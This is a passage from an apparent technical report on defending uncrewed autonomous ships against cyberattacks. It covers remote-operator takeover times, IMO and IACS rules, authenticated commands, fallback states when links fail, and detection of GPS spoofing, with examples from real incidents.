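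The IMO's MASS Code addresses both of the Navy's problems in its chapter on connectivity. Under the Code, the connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure, a standard that two Starlink antennas would not have met in August. The owner should also rank data by importance in advance so that, when capacity falls, an alert of a few hundred bytes can go ahead of a video stream.

### How long operators need

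In the example, the operator takes 180 seconds to understand what is happening, which is half the time the shore uses. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, reports a similar figure from a survey of 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. In an emergency, the masters needed an average of 2.9 minutes (174 seconds) to get there and understand the situation well enough to decide. For the most stressful call they could remember, they estimated that they had 8.1 minutes (486 seconds) available.

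The slower answers matter more to a defender. Nine of the 47 masters gave five minutes for an emergency, which would save the ship in the example with 18 seconds to spare. The longest answer was ten minutes, by which time the ship would have been aground for nearly five. Veteran captains gave much the same times as new ones.

Remote operators may do better or worse than this. They already sit at their consoles, whereas the masters had to walk to the bridge. *Foundation models on the bridge*, by Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), cites an experiment on highly automated inland vessels which suggests that takeover can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. But the masters had an officer waiting to brief them, while an operator ashore would begin with only the alarms. Of the 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 found the briefing effective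 and only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. The survey is small and relies on memory.

None of this work involved a cyberattack, which should take longer to understand than a failed engine because the operator has to work out which screens to trust before choosing a response. For an attack on data, 180 seconds is probably optimistic unless the alert shows which source is wrong and why.

Some evidence supports making decisions on shore. The University of York's *Boundaries of autonomy* describes a project in which operators on land detected and diagnosed dangerous deviations by autonomous vessels in time to act. The project covered vessels near the coast, in simulation and in real conditions. Communication links are usually good near the coast, though shoals and other ships are also closer.

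### One operator and several ships

The delay is longer when the operator is already busy. If the same false signal pushes three ships towards three shoals, each 500 m away, and one operator deals with them in turn, the first ship turns away after 362 seconds. The operator needs another 180 seconds to understand the situation of each of the other ships, so the second would finish its turn after 542 seconds and the third after 722, too late for either to avoid running aground.

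Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, put 32 people in charge of simulated vessels. In one task the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and in the other the participant had to spot the event and take over. People performed worse with three vessels than with one, worse with 20 seconds to act than with 60, and worse without software to support their decisions. Gamers did as well as trained navigators. Half an hour of passive watching bored participants more than five minutes did, but it affected their performance only slightly. This is mildly reassuring, although a real watch lasts for hours.

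As of December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator could reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Even if one person can watch six ships, the safe assumption for an attack on the whole fleet is that they can rescue only one at a time. The other five therefore need onboard defences that can hold out until the operator can help them.

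### People and software as a team

*Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, by Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones of the University of Plymouth, examines how operators and software should share the work during an attack. The researchers interviewed 76 people from 16 countries in 2024, including shipowners, equipment makers, regulators, naval staff and cadets. Eighteen of them had worked in maritime cyber security. Interviewees expected the navigation system to do 99% of the work and people to make the remaining 1% of decisions, which the software is too limited to make safely. They considered that 1% as valuable as the rest because a single intervention could prevent a catastrophe.

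This split is a problem because an attacker can choose when the 1% arises. A decision that goes to a person because it is difficult may also be urgent, and its difficulty does not lengthen *H*.

Interviewees also wanted operators to learn to tell an attack from an ordinary fault, which the industry still finds hard. The ship can often respond before anyone knows which it is. If its satellite position is wrong, it should stop relying on that position whether the cause is a spoofer or a broken receiver, and its response must work in either case. Switching to an identical spare receiver would fix only a fault, because under spoofing the spare would pick up the same false signal. The ship can instead switch at once to radar and a compass, which works in both cases, and leave the diagnosis to people ashore, who may need hours and the maker's help.

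Interviewees favoured putting a cyber analyst beside the navigators to make the diagnosis, because they doubted one person could do both jobs. They also warned that a security team might learn that a ship was no longer seaworthy while its master remained unaware. An analyst in the same room should shorten *U*, but one on call at home or working for a contractor in another time zone will lengthen it.

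Palbar Misas and colleagues did not test these opinions in an exercise. *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* (2025), from another Plymouth project, reports penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) on real AI software, remote operations centres and autonomous vessels. Remote operations centres can also be attacked, so sending a decision ashore does not automatically make it more secure.

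Software can also cut the time a person needs. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a ship's system that detects a problem, works out a solution and carries it out once the operator approves. If the operator rejects the solution, or the system has none, the operator steers by hand. The response is likely to be slowest when only the operator detects the problem, because *D* then depends on somebody looking at the right screen, and that screen may show the ship exactly on course if its position has been spoofed.

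### IMO's demands on masters and operators

The MASS Code requires every ship to have a human master, who should also have the means to intervene when necessary. Remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Before they take over, they should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation. IMO does not specify how many seconds are ample, so the owner has to show that the time is sufficient. The calculation above is one way to do this.

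A ship may have several masters during a voyage but only one at a time, and it should never be possible to control it from two places at once. This matters for security because an intruder may pose as a second control station. When command passes from one centre to another, the new master needs time to learn about the ship and the situation before taking over. An attack is a bad time to begin this briefing, and an owner who relies on a back-up centre should add its briefing time to *U*.

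The Code's chapter on alerts addresses the operator's workload. Where practicable, one situation should produce one alert, and the alert should explain the consequences well enough for the operator to decide what to do. The system should keep alerts to a minimum, especially high-priority ones. Cyber defences can easily produce several alerts for one situation. In the shoal example, the receiver, the radar comparison, the autopilot and the network monitor might each raise an alarm about the same false position. Software on board should combine them into one message, such as "satellite position wrong by 60 m, ship moving towards shoal, ready to steer by radar". False alarms also add to the operator's workload.

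In a centre that watches several ships, consoles should sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass some ships to another console. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm, even if it looks minor on each. This rule is useful for spotting attacks, because two ships that report small position errors in the same hour may have been affected by the same spoofer. IMO also gives the example of a centre approved to control one ship, for which adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval.

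### A master who cannot reach the ship

Operators are supposed to be able to take over the ship at all times, but IMO evidently expects them to lose contact sometimes, since a ship that loses communication after a security incident should enter a fallback state and stay there until secure contact returns. These two provisions are compatible only if human control includes decisions made in advance. The master approves the rules before departure, the ship follows them while it is out of contact, and the master takes over again when the link returns.

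A fair objection is that this makes a person responsible for actions they could neither see nor stop. Many of Palbar Misas's interviewees thought the master should remain responsible for a ship under software control but should not have full command responsibility, because the master may not know what is going on. IMO has not adopted that distinction. Under the Code, the master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times.

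A time limit on the operator's veto partly answers the objection. In the shoal example, the ship has to start turning within 410 seconds. It could send its proposed turn ashore at 60 seconds and carry it out at 300 seconds unless the operator forbade it, which would give the operator nearly four minutes to object. If the link were down or the operator busy, the ship would still start turning 110 seconds before the deadline. However, it would drift 240 m closer to the shoal while it waited, so this works only where there is room.

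Like any override, the veto can be misused. An intruder in the remote operations centre could use it to keep the ship on course for the shoal. IMO wants the means of overriding the navigation system to be simple, immediate and independent of the system they control, but these qualities help an intruder with the right password as much as a legitimate operator. An owner may therefore want some protections that no one can switch off from the shore alone, such as a minimum water depth. These could conflict with the duty to let operators take over, so the owner should settle the matter with the flag state's authorities before the ship sails. The ship also needs a separate procedure for when the centre is compromised.

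### Whether the defence on board needs AI

Everything so far shows that some decisions have to be made on board without a person, but not that those decisions need AI. In the shoal example, moving the decision from the shore to the ship saves 212 seconds, while even a detector that caught the false position instantly would save only 60.

A fixed rule could be enough. For example, the ship could compare its satellite position with one worked out from radar and a charted coastline, and stop using the satellite position if the two differ by more than 50 m for 30 seconds. If an attacker shifts the satellite position at 1 m/s, the gap reaches 50 m after 50 seconds, the rule acts at 80 seconds, and the ship has turned away by 170 seconds. An attacker gains little by shifting it more slowly, because the rule limits how far the ship can stray and not just the time. At 0.1 m/s, the ship would be only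 53 m off its track when the rule acted. A tester can check such a rule with a few dozen cases, and a master can understand it before approving it.

Rules have protected machinery in this way for decades. For example, the devices that stop an overspeeding engine easily pass the time test without machine learning.

Shipping professionals seem to share this preference for simple measures. At a webinar in July 2025, Riviera asked its audience to name the most important defence for ships that year. Network segmentation, dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others, got 35% of the votes. Crew training got 30%, and access control and supplier management got 25%. AI-based detection and automation got 5%, as did using blockchain to protect data.

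The poll is weak evidence about uncrewed ships. Riviera did not publish the number of voters, who were thinking about ships in general. They could pick only one answer, so someone who ranked AI second would count as a vote against it. The runner-up, crew training, is of little use on board a ship with no crew. The winning answer, segmentation, still makes sense under the time test because it is in place before an attack starts and helps without anyone having to detect or decide anything. Spending on segmentation therefore removes some decisions that AI would make faster.

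Two of the panellists argued for AI with people in charge. Tanvir Singh of the shipowner Seaspan wanted it to flag deviations before an intrusion turned into an accident. Ron Fabela of ABS Consulting agreed that it could help to detect intrusions, but said it lacked the context that human operators bring. If an uncrewed ship loses its link to shore, operators cannot supply that context until the link returns, and the ship has to rely on what its designers foresaw.

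Fixed rules are not enough when the right action depends on what something means. Christensen and colleagues made a rare direct comparison between fixed rules and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. They used 40 harbour scenes, each with a hazard such as a fire, a person in the water or a flag warning of divers, and asked at least 11 people per scene which of several short manoeuvres were acceptable. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of the scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50%. The model chose an acceptable manoeuvre in 68%.

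In the ten fire scenes, the model's choices took the simulated boat an average of 3.5 m further from the fire within a minute, while keeping course took it 4.3 m closer.

The test did not cover cyber security, and the researchers picked scenes in which meaning mattered, so rules were bound to do poorly. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error for the model and for holding position overlap. The model still made an unacceptable choice in about a third of the scenes and took 16 seconds to answer. It dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. A more serious problem for this purpose is that the researchers reached their models over the internet. A ship that has lost its link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so a learned defence counts as being on board only if its model runs on the ship. For future work, Christensen and colleagues list smaller models that can run locally.

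Stopping, the simplest rule, can also go wrong, because a ship that stops in traffic relies on other vessels to steer around it. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, describes a US Navy test off California in which a software fault stalled a drone boat. While officials tried to fix it, another drone boat ran into its side and flew over its deck.

### Sorting the decisions

A learned method is worth having on board when a response from shore would be too slow and no fixed rule can recognise the danger in time without constant false alarms. The table applies this test to some common decisions. The choices are judgements, and a particular ship may need different ones.

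| Decision | Who or what should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an engine that is running too fast | Fixed rule on board | Damage can come within seconds, and the limit is known. |
| Enter a fallback state after losing the link | Fixed rule on board | A timer is enough, but its setting should vary with the waters. |
| Reject a false satellite position near a charted coast | Fixed rule on board | The ship can measure the error against radar. |
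| Reject a false position in open sea | Fixed rule or learned method on board, or the shore | There is often time to ask, but the signs may be faint. |
| Detect unfamiliar activity on the ship's network | Learned method on board, alongside fixed rules | Nobody can list every attack in advance. |
| Recognise a hazard on camera and steer clear | Learned method on board | The right action depends on what the camera shows. |
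| Decide whether an incident was an attack or a fault | People ashore | The ship can be made safe first, and the answer needs wider knowledge. |
| Reconnect a cleaned system or change the voyage plan | People ashore | Waiting is usually safe, and a mistake could let the attacker back in. |

Some of these decisions can be split further into detection and response. A learned detector may be the only thing that detects a strange pattern of rudder commands, but the response can still be a fixed rule, such as limiting the rudder to small angles until an operator has checked. The ship can then catch patterns that fixed rules would miss, and after a false alarm it can still steer, though less sharply. Even that restriction could be too much in a narrow channel, so the rule would have to account for the ship's location.

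## Ordinary protections and a safe fallback

Before adding an AI-based defence, an owner should put six ordinary protections in place: separate networks, controlled access, authenticated commands, independent links, limits on equipment makers' access, and clean copies of the ship's software. Most of them work even if nobody notices an attack. The ship also needs a safe condition it can enter by itself when an attack gets past them.

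The closest thing to a common standard is a pair of rules from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members certify the design and construction of most large ships. *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), known as UR E26, covers the ship as a whole, and *UR E27* (2023) covers each computer system on board. The rules are mandatory for passenger ships and for cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, if they sail internationally and their building contracts date from 1 July 2024 or later. The first of these ships were reaching delivery in mid-2026, according to Air Freight News' *As ships under IACS UR E26·E27 enter the delivery stage* (2026), so there is little experience of how well the rules work in a real attack. ABS offers an optional notation based on E26 for older ships. E26 is only guidance for warships, smaller cargo ships and fixed offshore installations,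 so it isn't mandatory for many of the craft that now operate with no one aboard.

### Separate networks and controlled access

Under E26, designers group a ship's computers into security zones, and only traffic they have explicitly allowed may pass between zones. IACS does not let navigation and communication systems share a zone with machinery or cargo systems. Wireless devices need their own zones, and safety systems such as emergency shutdowns need physically separate network equipment. An intruder who gets through the outer firewall therefore still has another barrier to cross before reaching the engine.

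Separate zones cannot stop a false order that arrives by a permitted route. The navigation system has to send rudder and engine orders into the machinery zone, so an intruder who controls the navigation system can send them too. The machinery zone can at least reject absurd orders, such as one to swing the rudder from side to side every few seconds.

A crew can isolate a zone by operating a marked switch or unplugging a cable, but an uncrewed ship needs a relay to do this. It also needs a different test. In the existing pre-delivery test, the builder disconnects every network that crosses a zone's boundary and shows that the systems inside still work. Steering gear that passes is useful on a crewed ship because someone can stand beside it and steer. With no one aboard, the gear would still work but receive no orders. IMO asks that a ship be able to operate safely by other means if its navigation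 system fails. One solution is a second, simpler controller inside the machinery zone, with its own compass, that can hold a heading at low speed.

Access control gives each person and program only the access they need. A thief who steals a client's video account then cannot touch the rudder, but one who steals an operator's account can. Two of IACS's provisions need care on an uncrewed ship:

- Screens that operators need in a hurry may do without a login if they are in a locked area. Anyone who boards an uncrewed ship and breaks the lock would find a working console, so every screen should require a login.
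- Systems must limit failed login attempts from outside networks. An attacker could enter wrong passwords on purpose to lock out the master. Counting failures separately for each connection, and reserving one connection for the master, would make this harder.

### Commands that the ship can verify

Under the MASS Code, data should arrive unaltered and come from authorised, authenticated sources. To achieve this, the ship and the remote operations centre can share a secret key *K*. For each command *m*, the centre adds a running number *n* and calculates a short tag, *t* = MAC(*K*, *n*, *m*), where MAC is a standard message authentication function. The ship repeats the calculation and obeys only if the tags match, so someone without the key cannot alter or invent a command.

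The running number stops an attacker from replaying a genuine "turn to starboard" command beside a reef, because the ship rejects any number it has already accepted. It does not stop someone from intercepting a command and delivering it late. iTrust recommends timestamping commands and having the ship reject any that fall outside an acceptable period. But ships commonly set their clocks by satellite, so a spoofer who shifts the clock could make a ship reject its own operators' commands. The ship therefore needs a clock that keeps good time without satellites.

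Authentication shows which key produced a command but not who issued it, so malware on an operator's console can send commands with valid tags. It also does not help with signals from outsiders, such as most satellite positioning and AIS.

Authenticating every command also goes further than the classification rules require. IACS treats any network outside the scope of E26 as untrusted, including the remote operations centre's, since the rules cover systems on board. It requires cryptographic checks on data from untrusted networks and on wireless links, but not on ordinary wired networks inside the ship. The engine controller on a compliant ship may therefore accept unauthenticated commands from an intruder who reaches the machinery zone.

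### Independent links and data priority

A second link helps less if both links often fail together. Suppose each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each link's downtime has a cause that affects both, such as a power fault or a nearby jammer, both are down together for about nine and a half hours a year.

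A ship can also use two links to check one against the other, as iTrust notes. It could obey a command only if identical copies arrive over both links, but an attacker could then block the command by jamming either one. This rule suits rare and dangerous commands, such as shutting down the engine at sea, better than routine steering.

IMO wants the ship's concept of operations to include the owner's ranking of data by importance. The ranking matters most on a slow back-up link. At 10 kilobits per second, a 300-byte alert takes a quarter of a second to send, but it could wait 27 minutes behind a two-megabyte camera image. The ship should prioritise data by source rather than by the label on each message, because an intruder can label junk as urgent and fill the link.

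### Makers' access and clean copies

IACS forbids any remote session until someone responsible on board has accepted it, but an uncrewed ship has no one on board to do so. E27 allows a substitute measure if it protects equally well against the same threats, adds no greater risk and is not something the rules already require. The owner could propose that the master ashore opens the connection for a fixed time, to one system only, through a different channel from the one the maker uses. This is weaker than approval on board, because an intruder in the remote operations centre might also be able to approve the session. A second approval from outside the centre would help.

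IACS also requires owners to test updates before installing them, and to be able to interrupt remote maintenance and restore the previous version. If the connection drops, the system must log the maker out. On an uncrewed ship, this could leave an update half installed with nobody aboard to finish it, so the ship should install updates on a spare copy of the software and switch to that copy only when the installation is complete.

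iTrust advises owners to check the software's *hash* before installing it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing it with the hash the maker published exposes tampering on the way to the ship. This does not help if criminals altered the software at the factory, because the maker will then have published the hash of the altered file.

Clean backups let operators restore a computer after an attack. IACS recommends considering offline backups, which malware cannot reach. On a crewed ship, an offline backup can be a disk in a cupboard, but an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to plug it in. The ship could instead keep a backup in read-only storage and use a small separate computer to restart the damaged machine from it. Sending a full backup from shore would be slow, since 20 gigabytes takes about 22 hours at 2 megabits per second.

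Restoring a system does not remove the weakness that the attacker used, so operators should fix or block it first. They should also copy the logs ashore before wiping a computer, because wiping destroys evidence. Clean copies cannot repair hardware, or a device so badly overwritten that it no longer starts, as happened to the Iranian tankers' modems in 2025.

### Measures specific to autonomous ships

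The iTrust guidelines concentrate on ships that operators control remotely with no one on board. Many of their recommendations, such as antivirus software and prompt updates, would suit any company. Others deal directly with the missing crew:

- Send an alarm ashore when someone enters the ship, and lock the doors to its interior.
- Distribute the engine controls so that no single failure stops them, and choose computers that restart quickly.
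- Measure the ship's stability with several different kinds of sensor and compare the results.
- Flag data from the satellite link that are physically impossible.
- Use radars that can change frequency when they meet interference.

To decide what to protect first, iTrust divided a ship into its smallest components and calculated more than 5,000 risk values from the likelihood, impact and detectability of known types of attack. The navigation and situational awareness system had two high risks and 32 medium ones. The ballast water system came next, with one high risk and ten medium ones. An attacker can make a ship list by pumping ballast water from one side to the other.

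iTrust's ranking is a reasonable starting point, but an owner should adjust it for the ship's fallback state. The ranking puts anchoring in the lowest category, where protection is "good to have". If the ship is meant to anchor when attacked, its anchor controls belong in the top category.

### The minimal risk condition

Under E26, a system must fall back to a *minimal risk condition* if an attack prevents it from doing its job. IACS describes this as "a stable, stopped condition". The wording matches a definition for automated road vehicles in SAE J3016, as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), but a ship, unlike most cars, drifts when stopped.

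IACS applies the term to the affected system or network, whereas a fallback state under the MASS Code is a condition of the whole ship. EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, also uses "minimum risk condition" for the whole ship. Every system can be in its approved condition while the ship is in danger, so the parties to a contract should agree on which meaning they intend. E27 gives three examples of what a controller can do with its output after an attack: cut the power, keep the last value or switch to a fixed one. If both rudder and engine keep their last values during a turn, the ship keeps circling. If the rudder centres itself and the engine keeps running, the ship continues in a straight line and, at 12 knots, covers a nautical mile every five minutes.

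The more detailed provisions of E26 are less rigid than the definition. They also allow a system to hand control to another system or to a person, and they recognise that the right action may depend on the weather and the stage of the voyage. Designers of uncrewed ships should use that freedom. In March 2019 the engines of the cruise ship Viking Sky shut down automatically to prevent damage during a gale off Norway. The crew dropped both anchors, but the ship kept drifting and came within about a ship's length of grounding. Engineers on board needed about half an hour to restart the first generator, and with nobody aboard the ship would have depended on a remote restart.

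### Choosing a fallback state

Under the MASS Code, designers specify how the ship enters and leaves each fallback state and show that the state does not create an intolerable risk. IMO expects some ships to need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Machinery and power supplies must be able to support these states, and the ship must be able to drop anchor by remote control or on its own.

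The table compares six options. The assessments are judgements, and a particular ship or route may change them.

| Fallback | What it depends on | In a traffic lane | In a storm | Near a hostile coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Very little | Dangerous, because ships behind must avoid it | Dangerous, because it may turn side-on to the waves | Poor, because it is easy to board and may drift ashore |
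| Hold position | Thrusters, power and a true position | Poor, because it still blocks the lane | Poor, because the thrusters may be too weak | Poor, because it is easy to find and board |
| Anchor | Shallow water and a firm seabed | Poor, because it blocks the lane for longer | Uncertain, because the anchor may drag | Poor, because it cannot leave quickly |
| Slow down | Steering and collision avoidance | Often best, if it keeps moving with the traffic | Often best, with the bow towards the waves | Poor, because it stays in danger for longer |
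| Return or go to a refuge | Reliable navigation | Good, once it can leave the lane safely | Good only if shelter is near | Often best, if the route leads away from the coast |
| Hand control elsewhere | A secure link and a prepared operator | Good, if the handover is quick | Good, if the link survives the weather | Good, unless jamming blocks the link |

If a ship stops in a traffic lane two nautical miles ahead of another making 15 knots, the second ship has eight minutes to react. *Automated vehicles* (2026) deals with a similar problem on motorways, where stopping in the lane may be the least risky action but still leaves the car in an unacceptable place. A remote operator then has to leave it there, return it to traffic or let it continue slowly to the next exit. A ship that has lost contact with its operators can't rely on them for that decision, so it needs a rule for getting out of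 the lane before it stops.

Whether a ship can safely drift in a storm depends on how long help takes to arrive. A ship that drifts at two knots for the 13 hours that a technician might need to reach it will travel 26 nautical miles. If the shore is closer than that, the ship has to keep some propulsion running, even at the risk of damaging the engine.

Speed gives a ship only limited protection near a hostile coast. A boat travelling at 30 knots needs 24 minutes to reach a stopped ship 12 nautical miles away, and 40 minutes if the ship is heading directly away at 12 knots. Still, a moving ship is harder to board, and it may reach safer waters before anyone sets out.

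Many ships will therefore need an ordered list of fallback states for each stretch of the route, and the list should also suit the fault. Holding position is useless if the attack has falsified the ship's position, and returning to port is risky if the intruder controls the navigation system. In their experiment with a vision-language model, Christensen and colleagues let the software choose only from manoeuvres that kept the vessel in the water and at least a minimum distance from obstacles. An owner could limit the choice of fallback state in the same way. The software could still choose the wrong state, but only from an approved list.

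### How an attacker can provoke a fallback

If a ship stops whenever it loses contact, an attacker can stop it without breaking into its computer systems. Pirates with a jammer could wait near a suitable stretch of coast, block the ship's links and board it when it anchors. Feeding the ship a false position outside its operational envelope could have the same effect.

Repeated interruptions can also keep a ship from reaching port. Suppose it enters its fallback state after ten minutes without contact, and its operators then need two hours to check it before it can continue. Jamming the link for ten minutes in every 130 would keep the ship from making progress 92% of the time.

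A longer timer makes this harder but gives a real intruder more time, and it must still be shorter than the time to harm on that stretch of the route. The better remedy is a fallback state that doesn't help the attacker. In waters where boarding is likely, a ship that loses its link should head away from the coast along a route the master has already approved. After several interruptions in one area, it should stop trying to resume its original route.

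Keeping a ship's fallback states secret offers little protection, because the record attached to its MASS safety certificate lists them and the conditions for entering them, and the remote operations centre keeps a copy. The owner should assume that a determined attacker has read the record.

### When the remote operations centre is compromised

An intruder in the remote operations centre can send valid commands, so during an intrusion the ship has to stop acting on the centre's commands. Section 12.4.3 of the MASS Code sets out what should happen, and IMO wants the details in the ship security plan.

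The first step is to detect the breach early. The centre's own monitoring may miss it or be under the intruder's control, so the ship can help by flagging valid but unusual commands, such as a new voyage plan sent at three in the morning that nobody has mentioned to the port.

A separate mechanism should isolate the ship from the centre and shut down communications and control safely. It must not depend on the centre's computers or passwords, or an intruder there could block it. The company might give its security officer, who works in another building, a key that can only send the ship an instruction, over a different satellite network, to reject all commands from the centre. Anyone who stole this key could send a whole fleet into fallback at once, so it may be wise to require two people to use it.

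The ship then enters a fallback state, or another control location takes over. IMO says this location may be the ship itself, which on an uncrewed ship presumably means that its navigation system operates alone. If so, it should follow the last voyage plan that the master approved before the suspected breach, since the intruder may have changed the current one. For a handover to a second centre, the Code calls for a transfer with no loss of control and no time when both centres have control. Normally the old centre would release the ship first, but an intruder will refuse to do so. The new centre therefore needs a way to take control without the old one's consent, protected by keys that the old centre has never held.

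The ship should reconnect to the original centre only after someone has secured the centre and validated the result. IMO does not define validation. At a minimum, staff should rebuild the consoles from clean copies, replace every password and key, and check each ship for changes the intruder left behind. Under the Code, ships keep operational data for at least 30 days. An intruder who had access for longer may have made changes that no longer appear in the logs, so owners should keep records of settings and software versions for much longer.

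The rules are looser when communication fails or weakens and nobody has detected a security incident, so the ship should enter a fallback state only "when necessary". A ship often cannot tell a jammer from a broken antenna, so the simplest approach is to treat both alike and base the waiting time on the surrounding waters.

### Encryption on ships that serve for decades

In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first three standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, which could eventually break many widely used older methods. A ship ordered that month might still be sailing in the 2050s, so its owner should expect to replace its cryptography at least once.

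Forged commands are a greater danger to an uncrewed ship than broken secrecy, because an attacker who can forge its operators' signatures can steer it. Encrypted traffic recorded today and decrypted in ten years will reveal mostly old engine temperatures, though any password still in use would be valuable.

The key a controller uses to check that an update comes from its maker may be the hardest part to replace, because some devices hold it in permanent memory. If attackers learn to forge the maker's signature, they can install whatever they like, and the owner can stop them only by blocking updates or sending a technician with new hardware. Buyers should ask whether they can replace every key and algorithm remotely, and what happens if the replacement fails halfway.

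Newer methods can also be slow over a narrow link. A signature made with ML-DSA, one of the three NIST standards, is at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a widely used older method. Sending the signature over the 10-kilobit back-up link takes about two seconds with ML-DSA and a twentieth of a second with Ed25519. The shared-key tags described earlier are 16 to 32 bytes long, and quantum computers threaten them much less. A ship can therefore use the large signatures for updates and for agreeing on new keys, and the short tags for steering commands.

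E27 names no algorithms but requires systems to follow accepted industry practice, which leaves room for the newer methods. During the transition, a ship will probably have to support both old and new methods so that a failed changeover does not cut it off. IACS requires a test showing that nobody can force the ship's connections back to a less secure version. Owners should repeat that test after the change and remove the old method once the new one has worked over every link.

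## Detecting false positions and intrusions

Ordinary protections cannot stop a false satellite signal and do little against an intruder who logs in with a valid password. An uncrewed ship has to detect both, sometimes within a minute or two and without help from shore.

### Jamming and spoofing at sea

Interference with satellite positioning is now routine in several seas. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* reports that it affected 11,600 vessels worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and about 6,700 in the fourth. In the first quarter of 2026, when the war with Iran began, the company counted about 978,000 events, 98% of them in the Middle East Gulf. Its figures for jamming include cases in which ships received false positions. By the third quarter, the worldwide average was 5,131 incidents a day, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers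 to learn navigation without GPS*. The same article gives 124,235 affected vessels for that quarter, more than 18 times the figure for the fourth quarter of 2025, so Windward has probably changed what it counts.

Other companies count differently again. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged only 1,735 events in the first days of the war, on 655 ships, and they typically lasted three to four hours each, according to Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. For someone planning a voyage, the share of ships affected is more useful than any of these totals. In early March 2026 about 1,000 ships in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman could not determine their position at least some of the time. That was roughly half the ships in the area, according to Couronne and Malsang (2026), in *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?*

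GPS interference also occurs far from war zones. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported losing GPS, and one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Local officials later said a GPS test was the likely cause, according to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026).

The best-known accident is the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, reviewed the data and concluded that fake signals had given the crew a false position. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, showing that the ship's reported track jumped onto a straight line before the grounding.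 Other ships in the Red Sea had reported positions on the same line in January 2025, and the latitude matched to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. The ship's receiver was therefore almost certainly picking up false signals. The tracks cannot show which instruments the officers relied on, or why radar did not prevent the grounding. The operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

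The collision of the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn off the United Arab Emirates a month later, on 17 June 2025, is a weaker case. Interference in the area peaked that day at 1,155 ships, by Windward's count, and Lloyd's List reported that Front Eagle's AIS signal had some interference. But MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the Emirati energy ministry, on preliminary information, attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Front Eagle's owner also called it a navigational incident. When interference affects half the ships in an area, some of those ships will also have accidents that it didn't cause.

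Shipping companies have responded by telling captains to refresh their basic navigation skills, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). In October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised mariners to practise finding their position by radar, by eye, by the stars and by dead reckoning (calculating it from speed, heading and time). On an uncrewed ship, software must use whichever of these methods the owner intends to rely on.

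### Checking a position against the ship's own motion

The basic check uses dead reckoning to predict the ship's position, then compares the prediction with the satellite position. Inertial sensors are useful for the prediction because they measure the ship's acceleration and turning without relying on an outside signal that an attacker could imitate. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a software module for autonomous ships that compares satellite and inertial positions. If they differ widely, the module uses the last recorded position and the ship's physical limits of movement to estimate which is more likely to be right.

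Suppose **p** is the last position the ship trusted, **v** its velocity and Δ*t* the time since then. The predicted position is **p** + **v**Δ*t*. Subtracting this from the satellite position leaves an error to the east, *e*₁, and an error to the north, *e*₂. The size of the errors means little until the ship compares them with what it would normally expect, so it divides each by its standard deviation, σ, and then squares and adds them:

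*d*² = (*e*₁/σ₁)² + (*e*₂/σ₂)²

Here σ covers the uncertainty of both the prediction and the satellite position. The formula holds only if the two errors are independent. If they are not, designers use a version with a covariance matrix, which accounts for the correlation between them.

With errors of 40 m and 30 m and a standard deviation of 10 m for each, *d*² is 16 + 9 = 25. If harmless errors follow a normal distribution, *d*² exceeds a threshold *T* by chance with probability e^(−*T*/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore lets 99.9% of harmless checks pass. The value here is well above that threshold, and a value of 25 or more would occur by chance only about once in 270,000 checks.

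The result depends heavily on σ. If the designer had assumed 20 m instead of 10 m, the same errors would give 6.25 and raise no alarm. At one check a second, the 99.9% threshold still gives 86 false alarms a day, the same as the detector in the earlier example. Raising the threshold to 25 would cut this to about one every three days if errors followed the normal distribution exactly. Real errors don't, and one bad reflection of the signal can spoil several checks in a row.

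Software usually makes the comparison with a *Kalman filter*, which alternates between predicting the position and correcting the prediction with new measurements, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of work on phones, describes one such detector. It relies on the assumption that satellite and inertial measurements agree closely when nobody is spoofing. The same assumption applies on a ship, though a ship's sensors are generally better than a phone's.

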